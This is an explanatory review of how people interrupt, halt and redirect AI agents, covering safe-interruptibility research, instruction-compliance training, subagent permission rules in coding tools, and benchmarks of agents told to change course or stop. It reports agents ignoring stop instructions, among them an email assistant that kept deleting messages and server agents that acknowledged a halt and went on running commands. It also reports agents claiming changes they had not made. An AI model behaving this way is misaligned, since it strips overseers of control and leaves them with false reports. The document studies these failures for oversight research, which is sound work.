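Operators may be able to learn the timing. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, had people redirect a swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. The participants learned to approximate it, and did better when displays showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. Sycara explains that such displays help because people recognise a group partly by its members moving together, and robots changing formation give few such cues.

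An interface could also indicate when the swarm is ready for another command. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating readiness from the time since the last command, how accurately the robots follow their heading and how closely they stay together. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, whether they can contest and override decisions, and how the display shows uncertainty.

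The manager in the purchasing example has a similar problem. If she cuts the budget and then changes the goal while her first message is still on its way, some agents may plan around the old budget and the new goal. With payments paused, she can wait for the agents to adjust to one change before she sends the next.

### When one agent's interruption teaches another

The robots discussed so far follow fixed rules. When robots learn from experience, an override can change their later behaviour as well as their current task. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adopts a policy, a rule for choosing actions that bring more reward. If people keep interrupting the agent in certain places, it may learn to avoid those places, or the people.

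Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a standard for single agents called safe interruptibility. As El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) summarise it in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns after arbitrarily many steps has the same expected value whether or not people can interrupt it during training. The agent should learn how the world works without learning the pattern of interruptions. The standard covers only what the agent learns, not whether a stop takes effect.

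El Mhamdi and colleagues show why safe interruptibility is harder to achieve with several learners. Using cars as an example, they conclude that the group would not be safely interruptible even if every car used an algorithm that was safe for a single agent.

In a hypothetical warehouse, robot A often drives through aisle 3, where a supervisor regularly stops it because people are working there. A's algorithm is safely interruptible, so the stops don't affect what it learns. Robot B drives behind A and has to wait each time. Because nobody has ever interrupted B itself, its algorithm doesn't correct for these delays. B learns that aisle 3 is slow, or that following A is a bad idea, and starts to take detours.

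The bias can then return to A, because B's detours are part of A's surroundings and A adapts to them as it would to a new wall. The interruptions thus change A's policy, even though A's own algorithm ignored every one of them.

The results for single agents rely on the Markov assumption that the future depends only on the current state. In the warehouse, it also depends on what B has learned from earlier events, which A can't observe. The original standard also relies on the agent eventually learning an optimal policy, so it is poorly suited to several agents that learn separately. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore introduced a different standard for such groups, dynamic safe interruptibility.

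In the warehouse, B could discard everything it experienced while A was stopped. The harness would then need to announce each interruption to every robot it might affect, not just the one it stopped. B would also lose real information if aisle 3 was slow for other reasons. The same care would make sense when developers train language-model agents on records of past jobs, since a helper's long wait could look like a bad choice of task when a person had actually paused the agent it was waiting for.

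### Learning to follow an instruction without expecting it

Under safe interruptibility, agents should learn nothing from an interruption, but a team that takes instructions must learn to follow them. In *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026) trained small teams of simulated robots to carry out a long task while obeying instructions in ordinary language that could arrive at any moment. For example, a robot might be told while cooking to "bring me the tomato" or not to use the left cutting board.

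The robots choose macro-actions, such as fetching a tool, which last several steps. A new instruction ends the team's current macro-actions and makes every robot choose again. While the instruction is in force, it also determines the rewards.

The difficulty is in how the robots estimate value, the total reward they can expect from a situation onwards. The usual method, a Bellman update, adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next situation. If an instruction may arrive with probability β, the value of a situation *s* without one becomes

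V(*s*, no instruction) = E[R + γ(βV(*s′*, instruction) + (1 − β)V(*s′*, no instruction))]

where E means the expected value, R is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of working on the ordinary task now depends partly on how well the robot would do under an instruction it hasn't received.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a robot can move to position A or position B. Position A is worth 100 if the robot continues its task and 20 if an instruction arrives. Position B is worth 90 and 80 in the same two cases. The chance of an instruction is one in five, there is no immediate reward, and γ is 1. Position A then has a value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, and position B has a value of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88. The robot chooses B, even though A is better for its current task.

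Lin and colleagues call this mixing cross-contamination. The robot's arithmetic is correct, since B does bring more reward on average if instructions arrive that often, but Lin and colleagues object to its goal. They want the robot to work on its current task as if no instruction could arrive, and to follow each instruction as if that were its only task.

When an instruction arrives, their method, Macro-Action Value Correction for Instruction Compliance (MAVIC), subtracts the value of the next situation under the new instruction and adds the value of continuing under the old one. For position A, the ordinary update would use 20, while MAVIC uses 20 − 20 + 100 = 100. Position A keeps its value of 100 and B its value of 90, so the robot chooses A. The robot can still follow the instruction when it comes because it learns separate values for acting under it. Lin and colleagues prove that, with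 this correction, a policy that is optimal for the combined problem is also optimal under each instruction alone.

The drawback is that the robots have no reason to prepare for a likely change. If the manager in the purchasing example often revised her goals, her agents would be sensible to start with the orders they could cancel. Agents trained to ignore the possibility of a revision would not do that unless the developer rewarded it separately.

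Lin and colleagues tested MAVIC in three simulated settings. In Overcooked, three agents and a human prepare dishes in a small kitchen. In Box Pushing, two robots must push a large box together. In the warehouse, three robots deliver tools to three workers. They compared MAVIC with naive training, which lacks the correction, and with separate training, in which each training run had only one instruction or none. A fourth team never received instructions and served as a baseline for the ordinary task. The returns below come from runs without instructions, and compliance is the share of instructions followed when they arrived at random.

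| Setting | Measure | MAVIC | Naive training | Separate training | Never instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Return | 122 | 4 | 104 | 152 |
| | Compliance | 99% | 93% | 99% | |
| Box Pushing | Return | 288 | 271 | 268 | 290 |
| | Compliance | 99% | 5% | 6% | |
| Warehouse | Return | 439 | 359 | 454 | 474 |
| | Compliance | 93% | 92% | 86% | |

The clearest example of cross-contamination is in Overcooked. Agents lost many points (for example, 50) for using a forbidden tool or ingredient. Naively trained agents learned to avoid the tomato and the left cutting board even when no instruction was in force. They needed both to cook, so they almost never completed the ordinary task.

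In Box Pushing, the naive robots made the opposite mistake and kept pushing the large box, which was worth 300 points, whatever the instruction. Separate training, which avoids cross-contamination by design, did no better. Lin and colleagues suggest that it has other weaknesses, including unstable training and too little practice at receiving an instruction mid-task. Some of MAVIC's advantage here may therefore come from training with interruptions rather than from the corrected values.

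MAVIC's results are good, but they don't fully support Lin and colleagues' claim that it eliminates the trade-off between following instructions and doing the ordinary task. Compared with the team that never received instructions, MAVIC's return was about 1% lower in Box Pushing, 7% lower in the warehouse and 20% lower in Overcooked. Separate training also had a higher return than MAVIC in the warehouse, though its compliance was lower and varied much more between training runs.

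Another test left out the second half of the correction. The update removed the value under the new instruction but didn't put back the value of continuing. This treats the arrival of an instruction as the end of all future reward, so position A in the earlier example would be worth 80. In the warehouse, this reduced version did about as well as full MAVIC when nobody interrupted the robots. With interruptions, it completed only 4.4% of episodes, compared with 96.9% for full MAVIC. Besides removing the new instruction's influence, the update had to teach the robots that their unfinished work still had value.

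The tests leave out the delays that matter in a swarm, because the software gave each instruction to the whole team at once and immediately ended whatever each robot was doing. The teams also had only two or three robots. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that MAVIC depends on accurate value estimates and has no specific method for giving robots practice with rare instructions. That could be a serious gap for an emergency stop, which an operator may rarely use.

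The robots followed some instructions with wording not used in training, complying 99.9% of the time with "the delivery is mine", for example. But when Lin and colleagues gave them impossible or irrelevant instructions, such as "fly" or "spin around the room", the robots chose the same macro-action for all of them with high probability. An operator watching a robot respond this way would have had no sign that it had not understood her.

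## Coding agents and assistants: messages, permissions and helpers

In the simulations by Lin and colleagues, the software sent each instruction to every robot at once and stopped whatever the robots were doing. With coding agents, which write and run software for their users, a new message usually doesn't reach the agent and all its helpers at once or stop their current work. It may wait until the agent finishes a step, and helpers in the background may keep working without seeing it.

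Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin can both start subagents that work while the user does something else. Both companies change their products often, so the details below describe the products as of 2026 and may become outdated.

### Who receives a new message

In an invented example, a developer asks Claude Code to make an online shop faster. Claude acts as the orchestrator and starts three subagents. One rewrites database queries, one compresses images and one updates the tests. Ten minutes later the developer learns that a colleague is moving the database and types "Leave the database alone."

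Her message goes to the main conversation, so only the orchestrator receives it. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude can send a running subagent a correction, which the subagent treats as normal direction from the agent that launched it. This avoids the problem from the purchasing example, where an agent ignores a new limit because it arrives in a tool's output. But Claude first has to work out which subagent her message concerns, and the guide gives no deadline for a busy subagent to read the correction.

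The developer can also open the subagent's transcript and message the subagent directly. Normally the subagent reads her message only when the work it is waiting on has finished. If she sends it with Ctrl+Enter, Claude Code moves that work to the background so the subagent can read the message sooner. The work keeps running, so a script altering the database will continue to alter it until someone stops the script.

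A subagent can start its own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, and normally waits for them to finish. A correction sent to a waiting subagent may therefore go unread while the subagent it started completes the unwanted work. With Ctrl+Enter, the waiting subagent reads the correction earlier, but the one it started continues under its old instructions until someone tells it otherwise.

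| What the developer does in Claude Code | What it reaches | What happens to unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
| Writes in the main conversation | The orchestrator | Background subagents continue |
| Writes in a subagent's transcript | That subagent, after its current work | The current work finishes first |
| Does the same with Ctrl+Enter | That subagent, usually sooner | Commands and nested subagents continue in the background where possible |
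| Presses Esc at a subagent's permission request | One action | The subagent continues without that action |
| Selects a subagent and presses x | That subagent | Its run stops |

Claude Code treats a person's stop as more final than an agent's. If Claude stops a subagent and later sends it a message, the subagent resumes. If the developer stopped it, Claude Code tells Claude that the subagent was cancelled and refuses the message, and the block lasts until the developer resumes the subagent. Anthropic doesn't describe any automatic way to undo the subagent's changes to files. A subagent can also leave a command running after its turn ends, and the guide doesn't specify whether pressing x ends that command too.

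Restarting a session can also undo a user's cancellation. Anthropic fixed a bug in which a background session stalled, restarted and repeated a turn that the user had cancelled with Esc.

The effect of the Esc key depends on the product and on what is open. In Claude Code's background session manager, Esc returns the user to the command line while the sessions keep running. Cognition lists Esc as the key that interrupts a working agent in Devin, but when the subagent panel is open, Esc only closes the panel, and the user must press x to cancel the selected subagent. According to a third-party copy of Anthropic's shortcut list, Claude Code has a separate key combination for killing all background subagents, which the user must press twice within three seconds. A user in a hurry could easily close a window and believe she had stopped the work.

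Other coding products show users which messages are waiting. Replit puts messages sent while the agent is working into a queue, where the user can edit, delete or reorder them, and has a separate option to interrupt the agent immediately. If the developer had already queued two more tasks, "Leave the database alone" would wait behind both unless she moved it up or interrupted the agent. Replit processes the queue automatically only while the user has a workspace connected, so a correction sent just before she closes her laptop could wait until she returns.

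Augment Code lets users interrupt with an urgent correction without losing the messages already in the queue. This is convenient for small corrections. But when users change the goal, the queue may still contain requests for work they no longer want, so they should pause it and check the messages.

Messages can also go missing. Aident AI's *Claude Code Queued Input Disappears*, a vendor's blog post, describes an unresolved fault in which text submitted during a turn vanishes when the turn ends. It advises users to press Esc, wait for the prompt, resend the instruction and check that it appears in the conversation. The post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the check takes little effort.

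### Permission modes and what helpers inherit

A user can set a coding agent's risk tolerance more dependably with a permission mode than by telling it to "be careful". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* defines a permission mode as a setting for which actions Claude can take without asking. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

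Companies can take part of this decision away from individual developers. Anthropic lets an organisation or project set the starting mode, which overrides the one in a developer's personal settings.

Auto mode is now the default on most of Anthropic's paid plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, so its risk tolerance can fall without the user changing anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure in tests that included a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. However, the tests compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a lower standard than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

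When Claude starts a subagent, the main conversation's mode determines how much freedom the subagent gets.

| Main conversation | Subagent |
|---|---|
| Manual | The mode in its own definition, or Manual if it has none |
| Don't ask, which refuses actions that would need approval | The mode in its own definition, or Don't ask if it has none |
| Plan, which allows only read-only exploration | Plan |
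| Accept edits, which allows file edits without asking | Accept edits |
| Auto | Auto |
| Bypass permissions, which skips approval requests | Bypass permissions |

There are a few exceptions. A subagent's definition can't, for instance, give it Bypass permissions when the main conversation is in Manual mode.

These rules can cancel a restriction that the developer has placed on a subagent. Suppose she defines a reviewer subagent with Plan mode so that it can't change the code. This works while her main conversation is in Manual mode, but if that conversation is in auto mode, Claude Code ignores the setting and runs the reviewer in auto mode too. To keep the reviewer read-only, she would have to remove the editing tools and the command line from its definition.

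A user can also grant broader permission than she meant to. In Claude Code, background subagents send their permission requests to the main session, each labelled with the subagent's name. If she responds to one by allowing that kind of action for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies her answer to the whole session. She may think she has given permission only to the image subagent, when she has also given it to the orchestrator.

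The guide is less clear about tightening permissions. It explains which mode a subagent starts in, but not whether a running subagent changes mode when the user switches the main conversation from auto to Manual. If it doesn't, the developer could see "Manual" on her screen while the database subagent continues without asking. The safest course is to stop the subagents, switch modes and start new ones. Similarly, an edit to a subagent's definition takes effect only from the next time Claude Code delegates to it.

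The orchestrator can't solve this by sending a message, because no agent's message can change a subagent's permission settings or approve a waiting request. This is a good defence against one compromised agent granting powers to another. But when Claude relays an instruction such as "don't edit anything without asking", the subagent's permissions stay the same.

In Devin, a foreground subagent asks the user for approval, as the main agent does, while a background subagent inherits the tool permissions the user has already granted, according to Cognition. In documentation from April 2026, Cognition limited general-purpose background subagents to tools approved in advance. The approvals a user gives early in a session can therefore determine what a background subagent does later, out of the user's sight. Users can bring a background subagent to the foreground, where it should ask for approval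 of anything they have not yet approved.

### What one harness developer tested

Product documentation describes intended behaviour. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) compares intended with actual behaviour in a single desktop harness, Crewroom, which Joshi built. It sets out 30 design decisions and turns them into 83 rules, such as "after a stop is accepted, no tool starts". Joshi marked 56 rules as tested in Crewroom, 12 as believed (mostly meaning reasoned or seen only once) and 15 as open (unresolved or found false).

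| Subject | Tested in Crewroom | Believed or open |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | No new tool or model request starts; waiting approval requests disappear; helpers stop | Open: the model later hears only the truth about what happened; the program exits properly |
| Messages sent during work | Each reaches the model in exactly one request and survives a restart | Believed: each appears in only one place on the screen |
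| Approval requests | The harness shows its own warning before the agent's explanation; it never answers for the user | Open: whether a request should survive a restart |
| Helpers | Their status shows their real outcome; stopping the parent stops them and records who did it | Believed: what to do when a helper asks for approval and nobody sees it |

Most tests replaced the model with a script that returned prepared replies. This lets a developer repeat a difficult case exactly, such as a stop message that arrives while a tool is starting. These tests show whether the harness delivers a message, but not whether a real model would follow it.

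Joshi ran Crewroom in a mode that performs one job and exits, then pressed Ctrl+C during a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and completed its side effect. Crewroom also reported that a command with a three-second timeout had timed out, but that command kept running and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

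A harness can therefore follow the rule against starting anything new and still let an action that is already running do all the damage. If the developer's database script takes 30 seconds and she orders a stop after five, she would see a confirmation while the script still had 25 seconds of changes to make.

Approval requests can also cause problems if they stay open after a stop. Suppose a subagent is waiting for permission to delete a table when the developer presses stop. If she clicks "Allow" an hour later, the deletion might go ahead. Crewroom passed the test for this by withdrawing pending requests and rejecting late answers. Joshi also wants the harness to tell the model that nobody refused the action. A message such as "denied, do not retry" might lead the agent to avoid the step even after the developer resumes the work.

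The choice is harder when a developer walks away. If requests expire and count as refusals, the software has decided for her, but if they never expire, the work can stall indefinitely. Joshi recalls that four of five harnesses waited without a limit. The study proposes immediately refusing anything that needs a person when the work was started by a schedule or another agent. Joshi believes this is right but has not fully tested it.

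Tightening a rule can also fail. Joshi lists the danger that an old "always allow" can override a newer prohibition. Crewroom did not meet the broader requirement to check prohibitions before any other permissions.

Joshi was the only person who scored Crewroom. Of the 30 checklist items, Crewroom passed 11 and failed 14, and five were not tested. The failures are more convincing than the passes, since a developer has little reason to invent faults in their own product. Joshi also tried ten other harnesses by hand but did not record their versions or dates, so the study's findings about them are from memory.

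### Revising a subagent or replacing it

After the message "Leave the database alone", the developer decides that the shop should store frequently used results instead of running faster queries. The database subagent has already rewritten 12 of 30 queries. Claude can revise the subagent's task or start another subagent for the new task.

If Claude revises the task, the subagent's history still shows which 12 queries it changed and why, so it can restore them. But that history is also full of plans for the old goal, and the subagent may keep treating faster queries as part of the job. A replacement starts with only Claude's task description. If the description leaves out the 12 altered queries, the new subagent may build on them when they should be restored.

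Claude Code supports both methods for most subagents. It also has forks, which begin with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork started after the developer's message would have the colleague's move in its context, while an ordinary subagent would have it only if Claude or a project file mentioned it.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* argues for revision on grounds of speed. In many existing systems, the orchestrator sets a subagent's goal, background information, tools and step budget at the start, and can change them only by waiting for the subagent to finish and creating another. The paper puts a limit on how often such a system can react in time. If a subagent needs at least *H* steps to do coherent work, a problem is equally likely to arise at any step, and a correction helps only within δ steps, then

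probability of a timely correction ≤ δ / *H*

If a subagent needs 40 steps and a correction helps only if it arrives within five, the probability that it arrives in time is at most 12.5%. The average wait would be about 20 steps. Shorter tasks would reduce the wait, but the orchestrator would have to explain the background to a new subagent more often.

The paper's pause-and-ask design avoids that wait, and each request includes evidence from the subagent's work. Across benchmarks in research, digital assistance and software engineering, the design raised task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest competing method. The gain covers every kind of obstacle, such as missing tools and unclear tasks, so it doesn't measure how well agents handle a user's change of mind.

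The mechanism also depends on the subagent noticing a problem. The database subagent may be making good progress on queries and have no reason to pause, because only the developer knows about the colleague's move. An override from a principal therefore needs a channel from the orchestrator to a subagent that hasn't asked for help.

The paper's training method uses subagents' requests to teach the orchestrator to delegate better, but it aims to leave out requests that arise because the user changed the requirements. Otherwise the orchestrator might learn that its original instructions were bad, much as the warehouse robot learned that aisle 3 was slow.

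### Editing the plan

The developer could also change the plan Claude uses to assign the work. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such edits along three dimensions: a user can describe a change in words or alter the plan's structure directly, apply it to the whole plan or one part, and work on broad aims or detailed steps. For example, the developer might write "avoid the database" for the whole plan, or delete the single step that rewrites queries.

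He and colleagues built a prototype that lets people use both words and structural edits, and studied how people used it. Participants combined the two and faced trade-offs between effort, control and risk. In the shop example, deleting individual steps is precise, but the developer has to find every step that touches the database. Giving the general instruction takes less effort, but she has to trust the model to find those steps.

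*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes an interface that would help with the search. It displays the user's goals and the tasks beneath them, detects conflicts and pauses only the affected branches. In the shop, work on the images and any tests unrelated to the database could continue while the developer sorted out the queries. This saves work as long as the system has identified every dependency.

OrchVis measures progress with a score that adds the share of hard constraints satisfied to a weighted share of soft ones. Depending on the weight, a plan that breaks a hard constraint can outscore one that meets them all. If the weight is 0.5, a plan that meets three of four hard constraints and every soft one scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a plan that meets all four hard constraints but no soft ones scores 1. The broken constraint in the higher-scoring plan could be "Leave the database alone". OrchVis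 also reports separately whether each goal has been achieved, and that report is worth reading first. Zhou has not yet tested the design with users.

### The OpenClaw email deletions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw assistant kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. OpenClaw is software for running an AI assistant through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. The case involved one agent, so there was no orchestrator between her and the assistant.

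Even a single agent may not stop when a user tells it to in an ordinary message. OpenClaw's current documentation distinguishes such messages from the /stop command. When a user writes to a busy assistant, a central program called the Gateway handles the message according to a queue setting. The /stop command aborts work in that session, including a prompt that is still waiting. The software may have changed since February, so the documentation doesn't establish what happened to Yue's messages.

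As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant runs one command that deletes 600 emails at five per second, and the user objects after ten seconds. If her message waits for the command to finish, she loses all 600. If the harness kills the command at once, she loses 50. If the harness stops the assistant but not the command, as Crewroom did in Joshi's test, she loses all 600 despite seeing a confirmation.

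A user might also have told the assistant to ask before deleting anything. That instruction can disappear during a long job, because harnesses summarise old parts of a conversation when it no longer fits in the model's context window. Joshi warns that free-form summaries drop constraints, and recommends restoring standing rules from their original source after every summary. An approval gate in the email tool would be safer still, since it would work even if the instruction had been lost.

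## Experiments on models told to change course or halt

In the experiments in this section, researchers put a new message directly into a single agent's input, with no orchestrator in between, and recorded what the agent did next. If the agent carried on, it was not because the message was still in a queue, as can happen with coding agents.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of real incidents, includes cases where users tried to redirect an agent and failed. If the user's message arrived, the failure has three likely causes. The agent may not notice the message, for instance if it comes at the end of a long file listing. The agent may misunderstand it. For example, an agent told to leave the database alone might stop deleting tables but keep rewriting queries. Or the agent may understand the message and carry on anyway.

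A reply such as "Understood, stopping now" shows only that the agent noticed the message. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, counts it as a failure when an agent acknowledges a pause but keeps calling tools.

Experiments in which agents are told to halt mainly test whether they notice and obey, because "stop" is easy to understand. Experiments that change the goal are a harder test of whether agents understand the instruction.

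### Changing a web task halfway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents InterruptBench, a benchmark built from 165 web tasks that people had already checked. The agent clicks and types in a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop or a shop's content management system.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 split each original task into an altered first request and a later message that restored the original, so that they would know the right answer after the change and could grade the result. In an addition, the first request lacks a detail that the user later supplies. In a revision, it contains a wrong detail that the user corrects, and in a retraction, it contains an extra condition that the user drops.

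Each agent first worked on the altered request without interruption. The researchers then replayed that run, inserted the user's message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue from the pages and forms it had open. Their main measure is

SR(*k*) = tasks completed within *k* actions of the message / all tasks

Most of the successes came within about ten actions. The table gives the final percentages, calculated from the paper's counts of tasks each model completed without and with the message. The paper's appendix swaps the labels for revisions and retractions, so the table follows the definitions in the main text, which match the published success curves.

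| Model | Addition, without → with | Revision, without → with | Retraction, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

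Revisions give the clearest evidence that the models used the new message, because the models almost never completed revision tasks without it. Retractions are a weaker test, because an agent could often pass by ignoring the user. Opus completed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without being told that the user had dropped a condition, even though every message was supposed to be essential.

Even the best model failed nearly half of the tasks, but it is unclear how much the interruption contributed, because Zou and colleagues did not report a run in which the agents had the complete, correct request from the start. Some of the tasks may have been too hard even without the interruption.

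One failed run shows an agent acknowledging a change without carrying it out. The user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland. The agent may have registered the new starting point, but it left the old one in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated the routes. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by accepting a new delivery address and then submitting a form it had already filled in with the old one.

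Interruptions changed how much text the models wrote more than how many actions they took. With additions, the average number of actions changed by at most one in either direction, but Haiku wrote about 1,700 extra tokens per task, an increase of 44%. The increase was largest on tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message. Opus used fewer tokens after a revision than without one, probably because it could stop looking for the wrong thing.

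In another test, the researchers interrupted each agent up to three times with a mix of additions, revisions and retractions. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message supplied something the task required, so the increase doesn't show that interruptions themselves help agents. DeepSeek's completion rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third message, and Mistral's rose only from 12% with one message to 14% with three.

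The paper also reports that large models cope better with late interruptions and smaller models with early ones. The evidence for this is shaky. The published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four positions tested, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The results for Opus and Sonnet don't have this problem. When the interruption came 80% of the way through instead of 20%, Opus improved from 47% to 57% and Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%.

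### Old instructions that still affect the answer

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models the same final task either in one message or through a conversation in which the user kept changing it, a comparison that InterruptBench lacks. They call it intent drift when parts of a request that the user has replaced or withdrawn still influence the result.

Their benchmark, IntentFlux, treats the user's intent as a set of goals, *G*, which changes in three ways:

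Add(*g*): *G* becomes *G* ∪ {*g*}

Delete(*g*): *G* becomes *G* \ {*g*}

Replace(*g*, *g′*): *G* becomes (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g′*}

Suppose the manager in the purchasing example wants chairs, delivery on Friday and a warranty. If she moves delivery to Monday and gives up the warranty, the set of goals becomes {chairs, delivery on Monday}. An agent that then pays extra for a warranty is following a goal she has withdrawn. The researchers kept a withdrawn goal in the test only if following it would change the grade, so that such mistakes counted.

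The 125 test tasks cover programming, mathematics, database queries, summaries, descriptions of data, and calls to software tools. A language model played the user and asked for the final answer at the end of the conversation without repeating the current goals. The table gives the percentage of tasks with full marks for five of the eight models. In the hard conversations, the user introduced more goals and values that later became obsolete.

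| Model | One message | Easy conversation | Hard conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 20% |

Each of the eight models lost 34 to 45 percentage points in the hard conversations. Those conversations were also much longer, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control with one model, Qwen3.5-122B. In the control, the user gave all the final goals in the first message and then kept confirming that nothing had changed. The control had as many turns as the conversation in which the goals changed.

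On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control conversation and 0.469 when the goals changed. The length of the conversation therefore explains about 0.04 of the 0.31 drop from the single-message score. In school mathematics, however, the model did equally badly in the control conversation and the one with changing goals.

The control doesn't prove that outdated goals caused the rest of the loss, because it also gave the model everything at once, while the changing conversation gave it the goals in pieces. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that models can lose track of a task when a user discloses it gradually, even if the user never takes anything back.

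The models often dropped deleted goals correctly. In the tool-call tasks, a common error was to put a replacement value in the wrong field. If the manager moved a delivery from York to Leeds, for example, an agent might enter Leeds as the billing address and still send the chairs to York. Because the agent had used the new value, a quick search of the order for "Leeds" would suggest that it had made the change correctly.

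### Repairing the goal

To reduce intent drift, Zhang and colleagues added a second model, the tracker, which keeps a list of the current goals. After each message, it removes whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. If an agent had picked a supplier only because it could deliver on Friday, the tracker would remove that choice when the deadline changed. The harness inserts the list just before the user's latest message and checks the format of the final answer.

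The StateForge system raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467 on conversations of medium difficulty. Two existing harnesses that shorten the conversation history scored 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can keep both the old and new values without showing which applies. The starting score of 0.367 differs from the 0.469 in the control experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

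Even when the researchers gave the model a perfect list of the final goals, it scored only 0.549, compared with 0.778 when it received the task in one message, so more than half of the loss remained. The model's input still included the old conversation, which may be a reason to replace a subagent rather than revise its task after a large change of goal.

The evidence for StateForge's elaborate tracking is weaker than the headline improvement suggests. In a rerun that gave simpler methods the same model-call and token budgets as StateForge, a neutral recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error.

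Users can also recap their requests themselves. In 100 simulated jobs that required tools, such as deliveries and travel bookings, changing goals reduced the agent's average partial-credit score from 0.697 to 0.594. When the user repeated the complete final request at the end, the score was 0.720. The share of jobs with full marks was 19% in all three conditions, so the benefit was limited to jobs that the agent got partly right. Still, a manager who has changed her mind twice would do well to restate the whole request instead of sending a third correction.

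Both benchmarks are unusual in measuring whether the agent reaches the new goal. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of spoken assistants, finds that current interruption tests are better at showing whether a system stopped or continued than whether it made the right change to the task.

### A halt during a server check

An agent told to halt has no new goal to misunderstand. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that a server can send to ask an AI agent to stay away or stop working. The paper's experiments test whether agents comply.

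In the main halt experiment, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini logged into a real server to check its health. The agent had to report disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes, using only read-only commands. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted and it should run no further commands. The notice appeared either as a message in the conversation or at the end of the command's output, where a server could realistically put it.

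Each combination of model, timing and position had five runs, for a total of 40. A later experiment again put the halt in the command output and added Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Where the halt appeared | Runs that acknowledged it | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later experiment | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
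| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later experiment | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first experiment, agents in both groups ran about 2.5 more commands after the halt, as expected if the halt had no effect. The check had four commands, so a halt after the first left three and a halt after the second left two, an average of 2.5. When the halt was in the conversation, agents typically finished the check and wrote their summary before mentioning that someone had asked them to stop.

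Munirathinam counted a halt as acknowledged if the agent's final message mentioned it. These mentions are good evidence that the agents in the conversation group noticed the halt. The lack of a mention is weaker evidence that the others did not, because an agent could read the halt, dismiss it and leave it out of its report. Gemini acknowledged the halt in at least three runs where it kept working, so noticing a halt did not always lead to obeying it.

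The models behaved differently when the server sent a request not to begin. GPT-4o-mini withdrew before a simple disk-space check in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11. Munirathinam suggests that withdrawing is easier at that point because the agent hasn't yet committed to a task. This explanation fits the OpenAI models' results, but Gemini stopped more often mid-task than at the start.

A milder request, to proceed slowly, had no measurable effect on any model. The task often took just one command, though, so the agents had little to slow down.

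Munirathinam wrote an interceptor, a part of the harness that scans every tool result for the halt signal and ends the agent's loop when it finds one. On a mock task with six models, it stopped 120 of 120 runs. Without it, the agents stopped in 28 of 120, or 23%. Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28, while the other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs. The design guaranteed the perfect score, because the model never got another turn after the signal. The experiment does confirm that the interceptor worked with real models' tool calls, and the interceptor stopped none of the 60 runs that contained no halt signal.

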